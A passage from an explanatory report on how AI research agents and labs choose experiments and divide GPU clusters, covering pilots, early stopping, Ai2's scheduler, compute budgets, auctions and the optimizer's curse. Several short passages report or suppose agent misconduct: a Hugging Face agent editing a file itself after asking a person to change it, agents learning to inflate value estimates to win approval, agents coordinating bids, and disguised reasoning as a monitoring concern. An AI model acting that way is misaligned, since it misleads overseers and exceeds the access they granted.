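Once the price rises above about 1.2, even the 60/40 pilot is better than going straight to the full run, so an agent that ignores the queue will run too few pilots.

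A pilot also changes where an idea belongs in the queue. *The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends Weitzman's rule to experiments with several stages, such as a pilot followed by a full run, or a training run that can be paused at checkpoints. At each stage the candidate has a new reservation value, and the agent always advances the candidate with the highest one. The idea in this example has a reservation value of 2,000 without a pilot and about 4,090 with the 80/20 pilot as its first stage, because the agent can stop before the full run if the pilot fails. The pilot therefore moves the idea ahead of candidates with values between those two figures. The idea's value then rises to 4,400 if the pilot is positive and falls below zero if it is negative.

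Vu and colleagues prove that this method is optimal when the candidates are independent. When one candidate's result gives information about another, no rule that scores each candidate separately is always best. Vu and colleagues checked the theory on small problems with known probabilities and did not train any models. Their theory also makes the pilot compulsory, whereas a laboratory can skip it. There is no equally simple solution when pilots are optional, but Beyhaghi and Cai report a result by Aouad and colleagues for plans that decide in advance which candidates get a pilot. The best such plan achieves at least 63% of the best possible value.

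#### Pilots in practice

Foster and colleagues also tested pilots in *AI Research Preference Models*. In the tournament described earlier, a model chose among 15 candidate programs at each step by judgment alone. In a second version, the model could first spend about five minutes on small experiments, which counted against the agent's 24 hours on a single H200 GPU. Foster and colleagues ran every task ten times.

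| How the agent chose among the candidates | Final score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| By the model's judgment | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| By judgment after pilots | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| By running all 15 in full | 0.748 | not reported |

The last row is an upper limit for this way of searching. Nobody could use it as a method in practice, because Foster and colleagues counted only the running time of the chosen candidate. Judgment alone closed 42% of the gap between random choice and that limit, and pilots closed 70%. The agent with pilots progressed more slowly early in the day but later overtook the others, so pilots may not suit a project with only a few hours of compute.

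The evidence that pilots beat judgment alone is weaker than these averages suggest. A randomly chosen run of either version beat a randomly chosen unguided run 59% of the time, and both 95% intervals reached almost down to 50%. The benefit was clearer in the separate tests on pairs of past programs, where five-minute pilots raised GPT-5's accuracy from 64.7% to 78.5%. Half-hour pilots raised it to 82.8% and four-hour pilots to 84.0%, so most of the gain came in the first five minutes.

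Some shortcuts made the pilots misleading. Accuracy fell sharply when the model removed the learning-rate schedule or simplified the data augmentation (random changes that vary the training examples), because the full programs often needed these to work. Pilots were more reliable on the full dataset than on a sample. Training for fewer passes over the data and dropping ensembles (groups of models that vote) did not make the pilots misleading. A pilot should therefore shorten the experiment and leave the part under test unchanged.

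The model also tended to stop before using all of its five minutes. Foster and colleagues told it that it had 45 minutes. They also had a second model suggest the next experiment after each report. Both changes improved accuracy.

### Planning more or running more

Judging and planning use resources too, so an agent has to decide how much effort to spend on choosing experiments. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a single budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) for planning and execution. One model writes and revises research plans, and another carries them out. At each step, the system either develops new plans from an earlier result or executes an untried plan.

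The system also explores less as the budget runs out. Exploration means trying something that looks worse now because its result may improve later choices, and late in a project there are few later choices left to improve. Yu and colleagues set the chance of following a branch of research in proportion to:

(average score of the branch)^α, where α = 1 ÷ fraction of the budget left, up to a maximum of 10

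Suppose two branches have average scores of 0.6 and 0.4. With the whole budget left, the agent follows the better one 60% of the time. This rises to 69% with half the budget left and 98% with a tenth left.

Yu and colleagues compared this system with AutoResearch, a simple loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes a program, runs it and keeps the change if the score improves. Both systems used GPT-5 and 1.5 million tokens per task.

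| Tasks | PrimeScientist: score (attempts) | AutoResearch: score (attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 AI research questions | 0.774 (13.3) | 0.702 (27.0) |
| 8 code-optimisation tasks | 0.482 (10.0) | 0.443 (17.5) |

On the research questions, PrimeScientist scored 10.3% higher than AutoResearch with 50.6% fewer attempts. The reduction in attempts is the more convincing finding. Without the task that showed the largest gain, the score advantage shrinks from 10.3% to 3.7%. On the code tasks, the advantage disappears if one task, on which AutoResearch scored zero, is left out. Each of these figures comes from a single search per task. When Yu and colleagues ran three searches on each of six code tasks with a smaller model, both systems scored 0.436 and PrimeScientist made 24% fewer attempts.

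The benefit of adjusting exploration to the budget is less certain. Over six tasks with two or three searches each, the adaptive rule scored 0.537, nearly always following the best branch scored 0.507, and choosing at random scored 0.502. A fixed setting between those two extremes should have scored close to them but scored only 0.452, so much of the variation may be noise.

In the code tests, planning used 38% of the tokens, and developing one set of new plans took between 100,000 and 300,000. This leaves little for experiments when the budget is small. On a task about speeding up a database, PrimeScientist scored 0.42 and AutoResearch scored 0.52 with 250,000 tokens each. PrimeScientist scored higher only at 750,000.

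Yu and colleagues did not count GPU-hours. If each attempt trains a large model, halving the number of attempts would save far more than the extra planning costs, but if attempts take seconds, the agent might as well run more of them. The 800-hour run in the pilot example costs about $1,600, which would pay for a lot of planning.

Choosing well also gets harder as a project goes on. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) examined public records of agents improving machine-learning code. In the first two rounds 70% of the changes helped, but from the sixth round on only 43% did. When a model gave a firm verdict on a change before it ran, it was right 82.8% of the time early on and 56.9% late, though it gave firm verdicts just as often. Showing it similar past attempts and their outcomes raised its late accuracy to 83.5%. An agent may therefore need more pilots or better records later in a project,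 even if it chose well at the start.

### Stopping runs early

A training run produces evidence long before it finishes, so the laboratory can start many runs and stop the weaker ones early. Successive halving is the simplest systematic way to do this. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes the method, which divides the budget equally between rounds, splits each round's share equally among the surviving runs, and drops the worse half after each round until one run is left.

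With 16 candidates and 1,600 GPU-hours, there are four rounds of 400 GPU-hours.

| Round | Runs | Additional GPU-hours per run | Total per surviving run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 | 175 |
| 4 | 2 | 200 | 375 |

Training all 16 candidates for 375 hours would take 6,000 GPU-hours, nearly four times as many as successive halving. But successive halving can drop a candidate that starts slowly and would have won, because half of the candidates are eliminated after 25 hours, less than 7% of the final training time. The method is sure to find a good candidate only if the budget is large enough for the early scores to separate good from bad, and nobody knows in advance how large that is. *Hyperband* (2016) reduces the risk by running successive halving several times, sometimes with many candidates and short first rounds, and sometimes with few candidates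 and long first rounds.

Successive halving uses only the current scores. A forecaster might do better by predicting where each curve will end. Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* on 682 real training runs. Each forecaster received the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicted the rest. The skill scores below compare each forecaster with a baseline that assumes the last observed value stays the same.

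| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Pretraining losses fall smoothly, so a program given no description of the experiment does almost as well as a language model. Reinforcement learning rewards fluctuate, and the language model's advantage there comes partly from reading the description.

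Zhao and colleagues then used the forecasts to choose which runs to continue. They replayed ten past pretraining sweeps (sets of runs that differ in a few settings) and stopped all but the most promising runs after 20% of training. With GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts, continuing one run per sweep was enough to keep the average gap from the best final loss to no more than 1% of the sweep's range of results. A rule that kept the current leaders had to continue a quarter or half of the runs to do as well. Choosing by forecast used 33.5% less training budget than that rule on one group of sweeps and 42.6% less on the other, and about two thirds less than training every run to the end.

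On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts were no better than keeping the current leaders. A forecaster can have some skill at predicting curves and still be unable to tell which of several similar runs will finish first. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs, an agent should therefore keep several leaders going for longer. Even for pretraining, the evidence comes from only ten sweeps, with one decision point in each run.

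Forecasts help most when the agent knows about something that has not yet affected the curve. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training. Two language models read a description of the change and correctly picked the better run in all 36 pairs where only one run had it. Picking whichever run was currently ahead was right 46% of the time. Successive halving would miss such a change, so an agent should check what is still scheduled to happen in a run before stopping it.

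No method reliably recognised runs that were about to fail. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of the failures. A laboratory still needs ordinary safeguards such as frequent checkpoints and should not rely on an agent to predict failures from loss curves.

#### Stopping the whole search

An agent also has to know when to stop looking for improvements. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives a rule that follows from Weitzman's, which is that the agent should stop when no remaining candidate's expected improvement is worth the cost of evaluating it. That cost should include the price per GPU-hour, so a search can be a poor use of the cluster even while it is still finding small improvements.

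The agent's progress so far is a poor guide to how much more it will improve. The best score in a research project stays flat for long stretches and then jumps. Zhao and colleagues found that no forecaster could predict a single agent's progress better than the simple assumption that it had already stopped improving. Forecasts based on several agents' attempts at each task were better. From the first 20% of those attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked tasks by how much improvement remained, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

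### Small-scale results that do not scale

Most pilots in language-model research use a smaller model, less data or both, so their value depends on whether the result still holds at full size. Suppose the 80/20 pilot is a small-scale run that sometimes predicts the full run no better than a coin toss. Each percentage point of such cases lowers the net gain from 654 by about 5 GPU-hours, and the pilot stops being worthwhile at about 50%. If the result in those cases is instead reversed at full size, the limit is about 25%.

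Real pilots don't always stay within these limits. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. It also cites evidence that small runs become unreliable for choosing training data once other training settings change. A laboratory can't tell from small runs alone which situation it is in, so it also needs some larger ones.

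The learning rate used in small pilot runs can greatly affect how well their rankings match those from large runs. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared rankings of training datasets from small and large models, using more than 20,000 runs. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 with the usual learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model tested when the learning rate was under 0.0001. This change takes almost no extra compute, although the finding covers only the choice of data and may not apply to optimisers or model designs.

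Agents do not always recheck their settings when they change scale. When Safdar and Saadeldin moved their agent from a 5.8-million-parameter image model to a 22-million-parameter one, on a task with ten times as many image categories, it kept the settings it had tuned on the small model, and several were now wrong. Removing mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, had improved accuracy by 0.68 percentage points on the small task, but adding it back improved accuracy by 0.77 points on the larger one. The agent rechecked its settings only after a person told it to.

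Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important ones whenever those conditions change. A laboratory can build this into the queue by attaching the model size and dataset to every accepted result. When an agent cites a result in a proposal for a larger model, the proposal should include a run that checks that result at the new size, and the total cluster time requested should include that run.

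## Dividing a cluster among agents, teams and people

The earlier calculations assumed that whoever picks the experiments knows what each one is worth, but nobody knows this when many teams and agents share a cluster. Each proposer knows its own work best and wants GPUs for it, and the person comparing the proposals has to rely mostly on what the proposers report. If a proposer can get more GPU time by reporting a higher value and loses nothing by doing so, the reports soon stop being useful.

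### When every job is high priority

*Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published in October 2026 by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes such a case. About 150 researchers at Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory that builds open AI models, share thousands of GPUs in clusters of 88 to 1,024. At any moment, they request two to three times as many GPUs as the laboratory has.

The old scheduler used priority labels to decide which job ran next. Researchers could also protect a job from preemption, so the scheduler could not stop it to make room for another. Each team had a limit on how many GPUs its protected jobs could hold at once, but not on how long they could hold them.

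Researchers gave up nothing by labeling a job HIGH, so eventually every job that ran had that label, and jobs with lower labels got no GPU time at all. Researchers could not get GPUs quickly enough for debugging, so some of them started jobs that did nothing and connected to them when they needed to debug a program. Protected jobs also stayed on machines that needed repair, and the engineers on call spent most of their time on tickets negotiating with the owners over when to shut the jobs down.

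The cluster's occupancy, the share of available GPU time assigned to some job, was 98% because an idle job that holds a GPU counts as occupying it. A manager watching that figure would have noticed nothing wrong. Rewarding teams for busy GPUs can make matters worse. Ai2 retells an anecdote from a 2011 paper about a search company that gave dedicated machines to jobs with high utilisation. Users then added infinite loops to their code to raise their utilisation.

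Ai2 first tried to control the labels more strictly, then gave important projects their own GPUs. Those GPUs sat idle between a project's experiments while other teams waited.

### Budgets of GPU time

Under the new system, Ai2's managers hand out shares of GPU time instead of GPUs. They cannot predict which jobs will arrive, because that depends on the results of experiments nobody has run yet, but they can decide in advance how much each line of research matters. The shares are hierarchical. In Ai2's example, one programme gets 70% of a cluster and gives half of that to one of its projects, which then gets 35% of the cluster however many jobs the other projects submit. On 1,000 GPUs, that is 58,800 GPU-hours a week.

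Every protected job now counts against its project's share. The protection lasts for a minimum running time, after which the scheduler can stop the job and give its GPUs to another. Ai2 calls this time-slicing. An idle job still holds its GPUs for a while, but that time counts against its own team's share.

Park (2026), in *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례*, a Korean summary of Ai2's account, gives the results of a 30-day trial.

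| Measure | Old scheduler | New scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Time within which 90% of debugging jobs started | 2 hours | 30 seconds |
| Occupancy | 98% | 98% |
| Machine repairs that needed a person | – | 74% fewer |
| Promised GPU time that teams received | – | 98% (lowest of 15 allocations: 90%) |

Repairs became easier because the scheduler can clear a faulty machine once its jobs have had their minimum time. But some researchers are worse off, because the scheduler protects an interactive session for at most eight hours, and large jobs can wait longer because the free capacity is scattered. Ai2 was still investigating the longer waits.

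These figures measure whether the GPUs went where the managers intended. If the managers misjudge a project, the scheduler will still deliver the share they set, and the figures won't show the mistake.

A fair share also depends on whether the scheduler counts past use, and over what period. NVIDIA describes two teams with equal priority and equal entitlements, one of which runs job after job while the other's job waits indefinitely. This can happen when the scheduler compares only what each team is using at that moment. NVIDIA's solution also counts past use, so a team that has recently used a lot of spare capacity moves down the queue and a team that has been waiting moves up. Counting past use matters more with agents, because an agent can submit its next job seconds after the last one ends.

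Unused shares should go to others until their owners need them. Runway, a company that trains video-generation models, reserves a quota for each team, lends out whatever the team is not using, and preempts the borrowers' jobs when the team wants its quota back. In *No Idle GPUs* (2026), Kafonek and Dorsey report that this raised GPU utilisation by more than 20 percentage points.

### Who sets the shares at OpenAI

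Under a budget, people argue about the size of each share rather than about individual jobs. In taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says OpenAI's most intense internal conversations are about allocating compute. Research also competes with customers for compute. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reports Brockman's complaint that demand for products such as image generation makes it hard to invest in research.

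Brockman described how computing power was divided on a podcast in October 2025, Business Insider reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, divided it between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share. This account is now partly out of date. Simo has left and Brockman runs daily operations, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

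A team may also not receive the share of compute it was promised. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20% and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs between quarterly budget meetings. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

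One of them said nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. In the first year, the team would get up to twenty times as much compute under the first interpretation as under the third. Under the last two, most of the compute was not yet due when the team closed, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far OpenAI fell short.

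The sources also told Kahn that after Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, left, the team no longer had anyone with enough influence to argue for its compute. A laboratory that reserves compute for safety research should not let that compute depend on one person's standing. It can state the share as a percentage of each quarter's total GPU-hours and report how many the team received, as Ai2 does for its projects.

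### Agents that hold budgets

In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, said on the company's podcast that agents now control part of its compute. The agents use it to plan and run experiments for the next Gemini, according to Schock (2026) in *Deepmind*. DeepMind has not disclosed how large that part is, and the podcast did not specify which experiments the agents may run or what approvals they still need, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*.

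Kavukcuoglu described one safeguard. DeepMind does not reward the agents' written reasoning during training, so that they are less likely to learn to disguise it, and people can read what an agent plans to do before it acts. This helps only if someone reads the plans, and Faisal found no information on how often anyone does.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, gave an agent a smaller budget of 11,000 GPU-hours to find the best mixture of training data for a model that answers questions about images. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, could use up to four machines with eight GPUs each. It chose its own experiments, while Hugging Face kept the model, the training code and the evaluation fixed.

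The agent completed 19 training runs of about 304 GPU-hours each, or about 5,800 GPU-hours in total, and seven other runs failed. The agent's best mixture raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 58.8% to 62.8%. Hugging Face's researchers had needed more than 200,000 GPU-hours to reach 58.8%, but the agent built on the data and findings from that work. The best mixture was also selected from the 19 runs by its score on the same benchmarks that measured the gain, so part of the improvement may be luck.

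The agent decided to make almost no use of a tool that had another model write new questions and answers for images. The agent calculated that one machine would need a day to process 57,000 images, less than 1% of the data in a run. Even if the run repeated each image six times, the expected gain was about 0.002 on the agent's normalised score, a quarter of the noise floor. Making the data and testing it would each take a training slot.

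Hugging Face called this reasoning a bit short-sighted, because several such jobs might have produced two million examples and made a difference. At the measured speed, generating that many would have taken about 6,700 GPU-hours, which is three fifths of the budget and as much GPU time as 22 training runs. By the agent's rule of thumb, the examples would have gained about 0.011 if the run used each one once, slightly more than the noise floor of 0.008. The agent's refusal looks sensible for this project alone. But other projects could have used the new examples too, and an agent with a budget for one project has no reason to count that benefit. Someone who considers all the projects has to fund shared data and tools separately.

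A limit on GPU-hours does not restrict an agent's other actions. After asking a person in three sessions to change the annotation program, the agent noticed that Hugging Face had not locked the file and edited it itself. The change was useful and broke no rule, but before giving an agent a budget, a laboratory should decide which files it may edit.

### Reviews, prices, auctions and lotteries

Fixed budgets are one of several ways to divide a cluster. The methods differ mainly in what a proposer loses by exaggerating.

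| Method | What an exaggerated request costs the proposer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Central review | Nothing, unless someone checks the result | Reviewers know less than proposers |
| Fixed budget | Time for its own other experiments | A good idea may arrive in a team with no budget left |
| Internal price | Credits it could have spent on something else | Someone has to set the right price |
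| Auction | The risk of paying more than the experiment is worth | The team with the most credits can outbid better work |
| Partial lottery | Nothing, if the request reaches the draw | The draw ignores remaining differences in value |

**Central review** suits a few large requests. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs $100, the same as 50 GPU-hours, a day spent examining a request for 10,000 GPU-hours is worthwhile, but an hour spent on a request for 20 costs more than the request itself. Reviewers can also be influenced by who submitted a proposal. Panels of astronomers decide who may use the Hubble Space Telescope, and since 2018 they have judged proposals without seeing the applicants' names. In the first such round, proposals led by women succeeded slightly more often than those led by men (8.7% against 8.0%), after years in which men had done better. The difference in a single round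 is too small to prove much, but hiding names takes little effort, and a laboratory could do the same for requests from agents and teams.

**Internal prices** let teams decide when an experiment is worth the GPU time. The laboratory gives each team credits to spend on GPU-hours, which cost more when the cluster is busy. Unlike a fixed share, this gives teams a reason to move flexible work to quieter times.

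**An auction** sets the price from the bids. Harvard University used one in the 1960s to allocate time on a PDP-1 computer, as Ivan Sutherland described in 1968. Users bid an artificial currency for time slots, and more important projects received more of it.

Auction rules can make honest bidding the best policy. Suppose three agents want the same 400 GPU-hours, which are worth 1,560 credits to the first, 1,300 to the second and 900 to the third. Under a second-price rule, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, the first agent wins and pays 1,300. Bidding more would not have lowered its price, and bidding less than 1,300 would have lost it the slot. If the second agent bid 1,600 instead, it would win but pay 1,560 for GPU-hours worth only 1,300 to it.

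This works for a single slot, when the credits have other good uses. GPUs for real training jobs are harder to auction, because a job that needs 64 at once gains nothing from winning 40. Agents that run on copies of one model might also bid alike or coordinate their bids, so a laboratory should test an auction in simulation before relying on it.

**A partial lottery** accepts the best proposals, rejects the worst and draws lots among the rest. The argument for it is that reviewers are poor at telling good proposals apart. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, all eventually funded. On average, two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications. Since 2021 the Swiss National Science Foundation has been able to draw lots when applications near its funding line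 are too close to rank.

Those 25 applications were all good, so the result supports a lottery among close competitors but not among all proposals. On a cluster, such a lottery loses little. Suppose the laboratory draws lots among proposals worth between 2.5 and 3.5 per GPU-hour, spread evenly, and has room for half of them. The draw returns 3.0 on average, and a perfect choice would return 3.25, so the lottery loses less than 8% on those GPU-hours. It also saves the time spent on close calls and yields results for some proposals that the laboratory would otherwise have rejected.

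A laboratory can combine these methods. Leaders can set each team's share of the cluster, as Ai2 does, agents can use small amounts of that share without approval, and reviewers can examine the largest requests. Each agent can then use a price on cluster time to decide when to use its team's share.

### From the laboratory's budget to one agent's decision

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 GPU-hours a week for experiments, but its agents request 25,000. The laboratory looks for the price in credits at which they would request exactly 10,000. One credit represents one unit of an experiment's value.

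| Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours the agents still want |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 |
| 2 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 6,000 |

The price should be 3 credits per GPU-hour. The optimiser test uses 400 GPU-hours and is worth 1,560 credits, so running it costs 1,200 credits and leaves a net gain of 360. To decide whether to run it, the agent needs to know only the price and its own proposal, not what the other agents want to run.

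Now the laboratory takes 4,000 GPU-hours a week away for a large training run. Only 6,000 remain, the price rises to 4, and the test costs 1,600 credits, slightly more than it is worth. Nothing about the test has changed, but the agent should no longer run it this week. If the price will return to 3 later, it has to compare running now with waiting:

net gain now = value now − price now × GPU-hours

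net gain later = value later − expected price later × GPU-hours

The agent should run the test now or wait, whichever has the higher net value, or drop it if both values are negative. Suppose the large run ends in two weeks, and each week of delay reduces the value of the test by 100 because less time remains to act on the result. Waiting then yields 1,360 − 1,200 = 160, compared with −40 for running now. But if the laboratory has to choose its optimiser next week, waiting would produce the result too late, and the agent should drop the test.

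The agent may also be able to run the test at once for fewer credits. Suppose the laboratory charges 1 credit for an unprotected GPU-hour, and interruptions force the agent to repeat some work, so the test takes 500 GPU-hours instead of 400. It would then cost 500 credits and yield 1,060, far more than waiting. But unprotected jobs run only on GPUs that nobody else has paid for, and a cluster as full as Ai2's may have too few of these for the test to finish in time.

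Prices restrain an agent only if it loses something by spending. A research team that wastes its credits has fewer results at the end of the quarter, but an agent rewarded for the number of experiments it runs, or for the share of its requests that succeed, loses nothing and will spend whatever it has. Whoever gives an agent credits should therefore judge it by the total value of what it finds with them, and let it keep or return any it does not need. If unspent credits expire, even a careful agent will spend the last of them on experiments that are hardly worth running.

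## Correcting inflated estimates of value

Internal prices ration a cluster well only if agents estimate the value of experiments accurately. Suppose an experiment needs 400 GPU-hours at 3 credits each, for a total cost of 1,200 credits, and its actual value is 1,000 credits. An agent that values it at 1,560 credits will run it, and the laboratory will lose 200 credits while recording an expected gain of 360.

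Estimates of an experiment's value run high for three reasons. Even an honest agent overestimates the proposals it picks, because the highest estimates are the most likely to be too high. An agent that gets GPUs by stating high values has an incentive to exaggerate. And any estimate can leave out some of the resources an experiment needs. Each cause shows up differently in a laboratory's records and needs a different correction.

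| Cause | How to recognise it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Chosen proposals disappoint, but a random sample would not | Shrinking estimates towards the average |
| Incentive | Stated values rise when funding depends on them, even for proposals nobody chose | Estimates from someone with nothing to gain |
| Omitted costs | Bills exceed estimates even when no proposals compete | Bills from similar past experiments |

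### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect of selection in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The "optimizer" is anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate, not a training optimiser such as Muon.

Suppose an agent has 15 ideas and room to run one. The true gains of such ideas average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate equals the true gain plus a random error, and the errors average zero, so the estimates are unbiased. Their reliability is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between ideas. Here it is 0.49:

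reliability = variance of true gains ÷ variance of estimates = 1 ÷ 2.04 = 0.49

The estimates therefore have a standard deviation of 1.429. If everything follows a bell curve, the highest of 15 estimates lies 1.736 standard deviations above the average. Only 49% of that lead reflects real merit, and the rest is luck:

winner's average estimate = 1.736 × 1.429 = 2.48

winner's average true gain = 0.49 × 2.48 = 1.22

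The chosen experiment gains less than half of what the agent predicted, even though the agent reported its estimates honestly and its errors averaged out to zero across the whole list. It was still a good choice, given that a random pick would gain nothing on average and a perfect pick would gain 1.74.

| Number of candidates | Winner's estimate | Winner's true gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
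| 3 | 1.21 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 15 | 2.48 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 3.58 | 1.76 | 1.83 |

An agent that writes more proposals finds better ideas but also overestimates their value more. Raising the approval threshold has the same two effects. If the laboratory runs every idea with an estimate above 1, the average gain is 0.90 and the estimates are 0.94 too high on average. With a threshold of 2, the average gain rises to 1.30 and the average overestimate to 1.35. A manager who raises the threshold after disappointing results will therefore get better experiments, but their results will fall even further short of the estimates.

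The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. With three equally good options, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. This excess falls to 0.54 when the true values are one such standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper; the original gave the last two as 0.22 and 0.05.

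#### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent knew about such ideas beforehand. Under the bell-curve assumptions, this means moving every estimate part of the way back to the average:

corrected estimate = average + reliability × (estimate − average)

Shrinking lowers the winner's estimated gain from 2.48 to 1.22, which matches the gain it delivers. If all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinking leaves their order unchanged, so the agent picks the same idea, but it can change whether that idea is worth running. Suppose each unit of gain is worth 500 GPU-hours and the experiment uses 800. Under the uncorrected estimate, the result is worth 1,240 GPU-hours, for a net gain of 440. Under the corrected estimate, it is worth about 610, less than the experiment uses, so the agent should leave the GPUs to someone else.

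Shrinking can also change the ranking of ideas when some estimates are more reliable than others. An idea with an estimate of 2.5 and a reliability of 0.49 shrinks to about 1.2. An idea with an estimate of 2.0 and a reliability of 0.8, based on a good pilot run, shrinks only to 1.6 and moves ahead of the first.

A laboratory with records can estimate the prior that the correction needs. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, had objected that nobody may know the right prior. *SAGE* (2026), which describes an agent that improves prompts through live tests, fits one prior to all 19 changes tested over eight rounds, including those that lost. The uncorrected gains added up to 29.4%, and the correction reduced them substantially because the noise in the tests was larger than the spread of the true effects.

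The average effect of a change may also be well below zero. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small test set. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposals helped. Suppose the average change loses 5 points, the reliability is 0.5, and a new change appears to gain 4 points. Shrinking that estimate towards zero gives a gain of 2 points, but shrinking it towards the average gives a loss of 0.5, so the agent should reject the change.

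#### How large the curse is in practice

Hu and Tang measured the curse by also scoring their models on 600 questions that were not used for selection. When the loops used 16 questions to choose, their final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on the separate set. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The same thing happened with GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts. When it started from its own best earlier result and used 16 questions to choose, it reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

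Shrinking the estimates worked well for single decisions. With 16 questions, it cut the average error in the winners' measured advantage from 5.0 points to no more than 0.6. Over complete runs, it removed most of the average overstatement, but errors between −8.5 and +5.8 points remained in individual settings. All the candidates in a round were compared with the same current version, so any luck in that version's score affected every candidate's measured advantage, and comparing the candidates with one another could not reveal it.

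Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias and used about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. The typical error in a reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as a typical gain. Confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred fresh questions.

### Reading a forecaster's slope

Bansal and colleagues found that all five models they tested underestimated the effects of machine-learning ideas, which appears to conflict with the optimizer's curse. When they fitted a line of predicted change against actual change, the slope for Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.61, so an idea that really gained 2 standard deviations had a predicted gain of about 1.2. A reader might conclude that the laboratory should scale such predictions up.

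That would be a mistake, because the slope starts from the actual result, and an agent choosing experiments has only the prediction. It needs the opposite slope, which shows how much an idea delivers for each unit predicted. For straight-line fits, the two slopes multiply to R², so:

share delivered = R² ÷ published slope

| Forecaster | R² | Published slope | Share of the prediction delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
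| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 68% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 62% |

The last column is calculated from the rounded figures that Bansal and colleagues published; they do not report it. It measures changes from the average idea. Ideas deliver about 80% of the change that the best model predicts and 62% of what the weakest predicts. The models underestimate many large effects, which flattens the published slope. Many of their own large predictions are also wrong, so the predicted changes are too large on average, which lowers the share delivered.

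Opus 5.5's predictions need to be cut by a fifth, a figure a laboratory can find only by comparing the model's past predictions with their results. If the model picked the best of 15 ideas, it would predict a gain of about 1.51 standard deviations, and the actual gain would again be 1.22. Dividing its predictions by 0.61 would turn a predicted gain of 1.0 into 1.64, about twice the actual gain from such ideas. Multiplying them by its R² of 0.49 would make them too low. That factor was right for the 15 ideas above because their estimates contained the full random error, but Opus 5.5's predictions are already cautious.

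Each idea ran only once, so the results include chance variation. This makes the published slope look flatter than it is, so some of the underestimation may not be real. It makes the other slope, the share delivered, less precise but does not bias it. The share delivered would probably be smaller in a real queue, which contains no ideas meant to fail, because the true gains would lie closer together.

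### When exaggeration pays

Shrinking assumes that errors are random, but an agent whose funding depends on the values it reports has a reason to inflate them all, as Ai2's researchers did when they labelled every job HIGH. Suppose its experiment is worth 1,000 credits and the GPUs cost 1,200. The agent would be turned down if it reported the true value, but it can get approval by reporting 1,300. Unless somebody compares claims with results, training that rewards approvals will favour agents that exaggerate, even if they do not intend to deceive.

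If some agents inflate their estimates more than others, discounting every report by the same factor puts honest agents at a disadvantage. Suppose half of the agents double their values and the other half report truthfully. Reports are 50% too high on average, so a reviewer divides them all by 1.5. An honest proposal worth 1,500 falls to 1,000, while an inflated proposal worth 1,000 is reported as 2,000 and falls to 1,333, so the less valuable experiment gets the GPUs.

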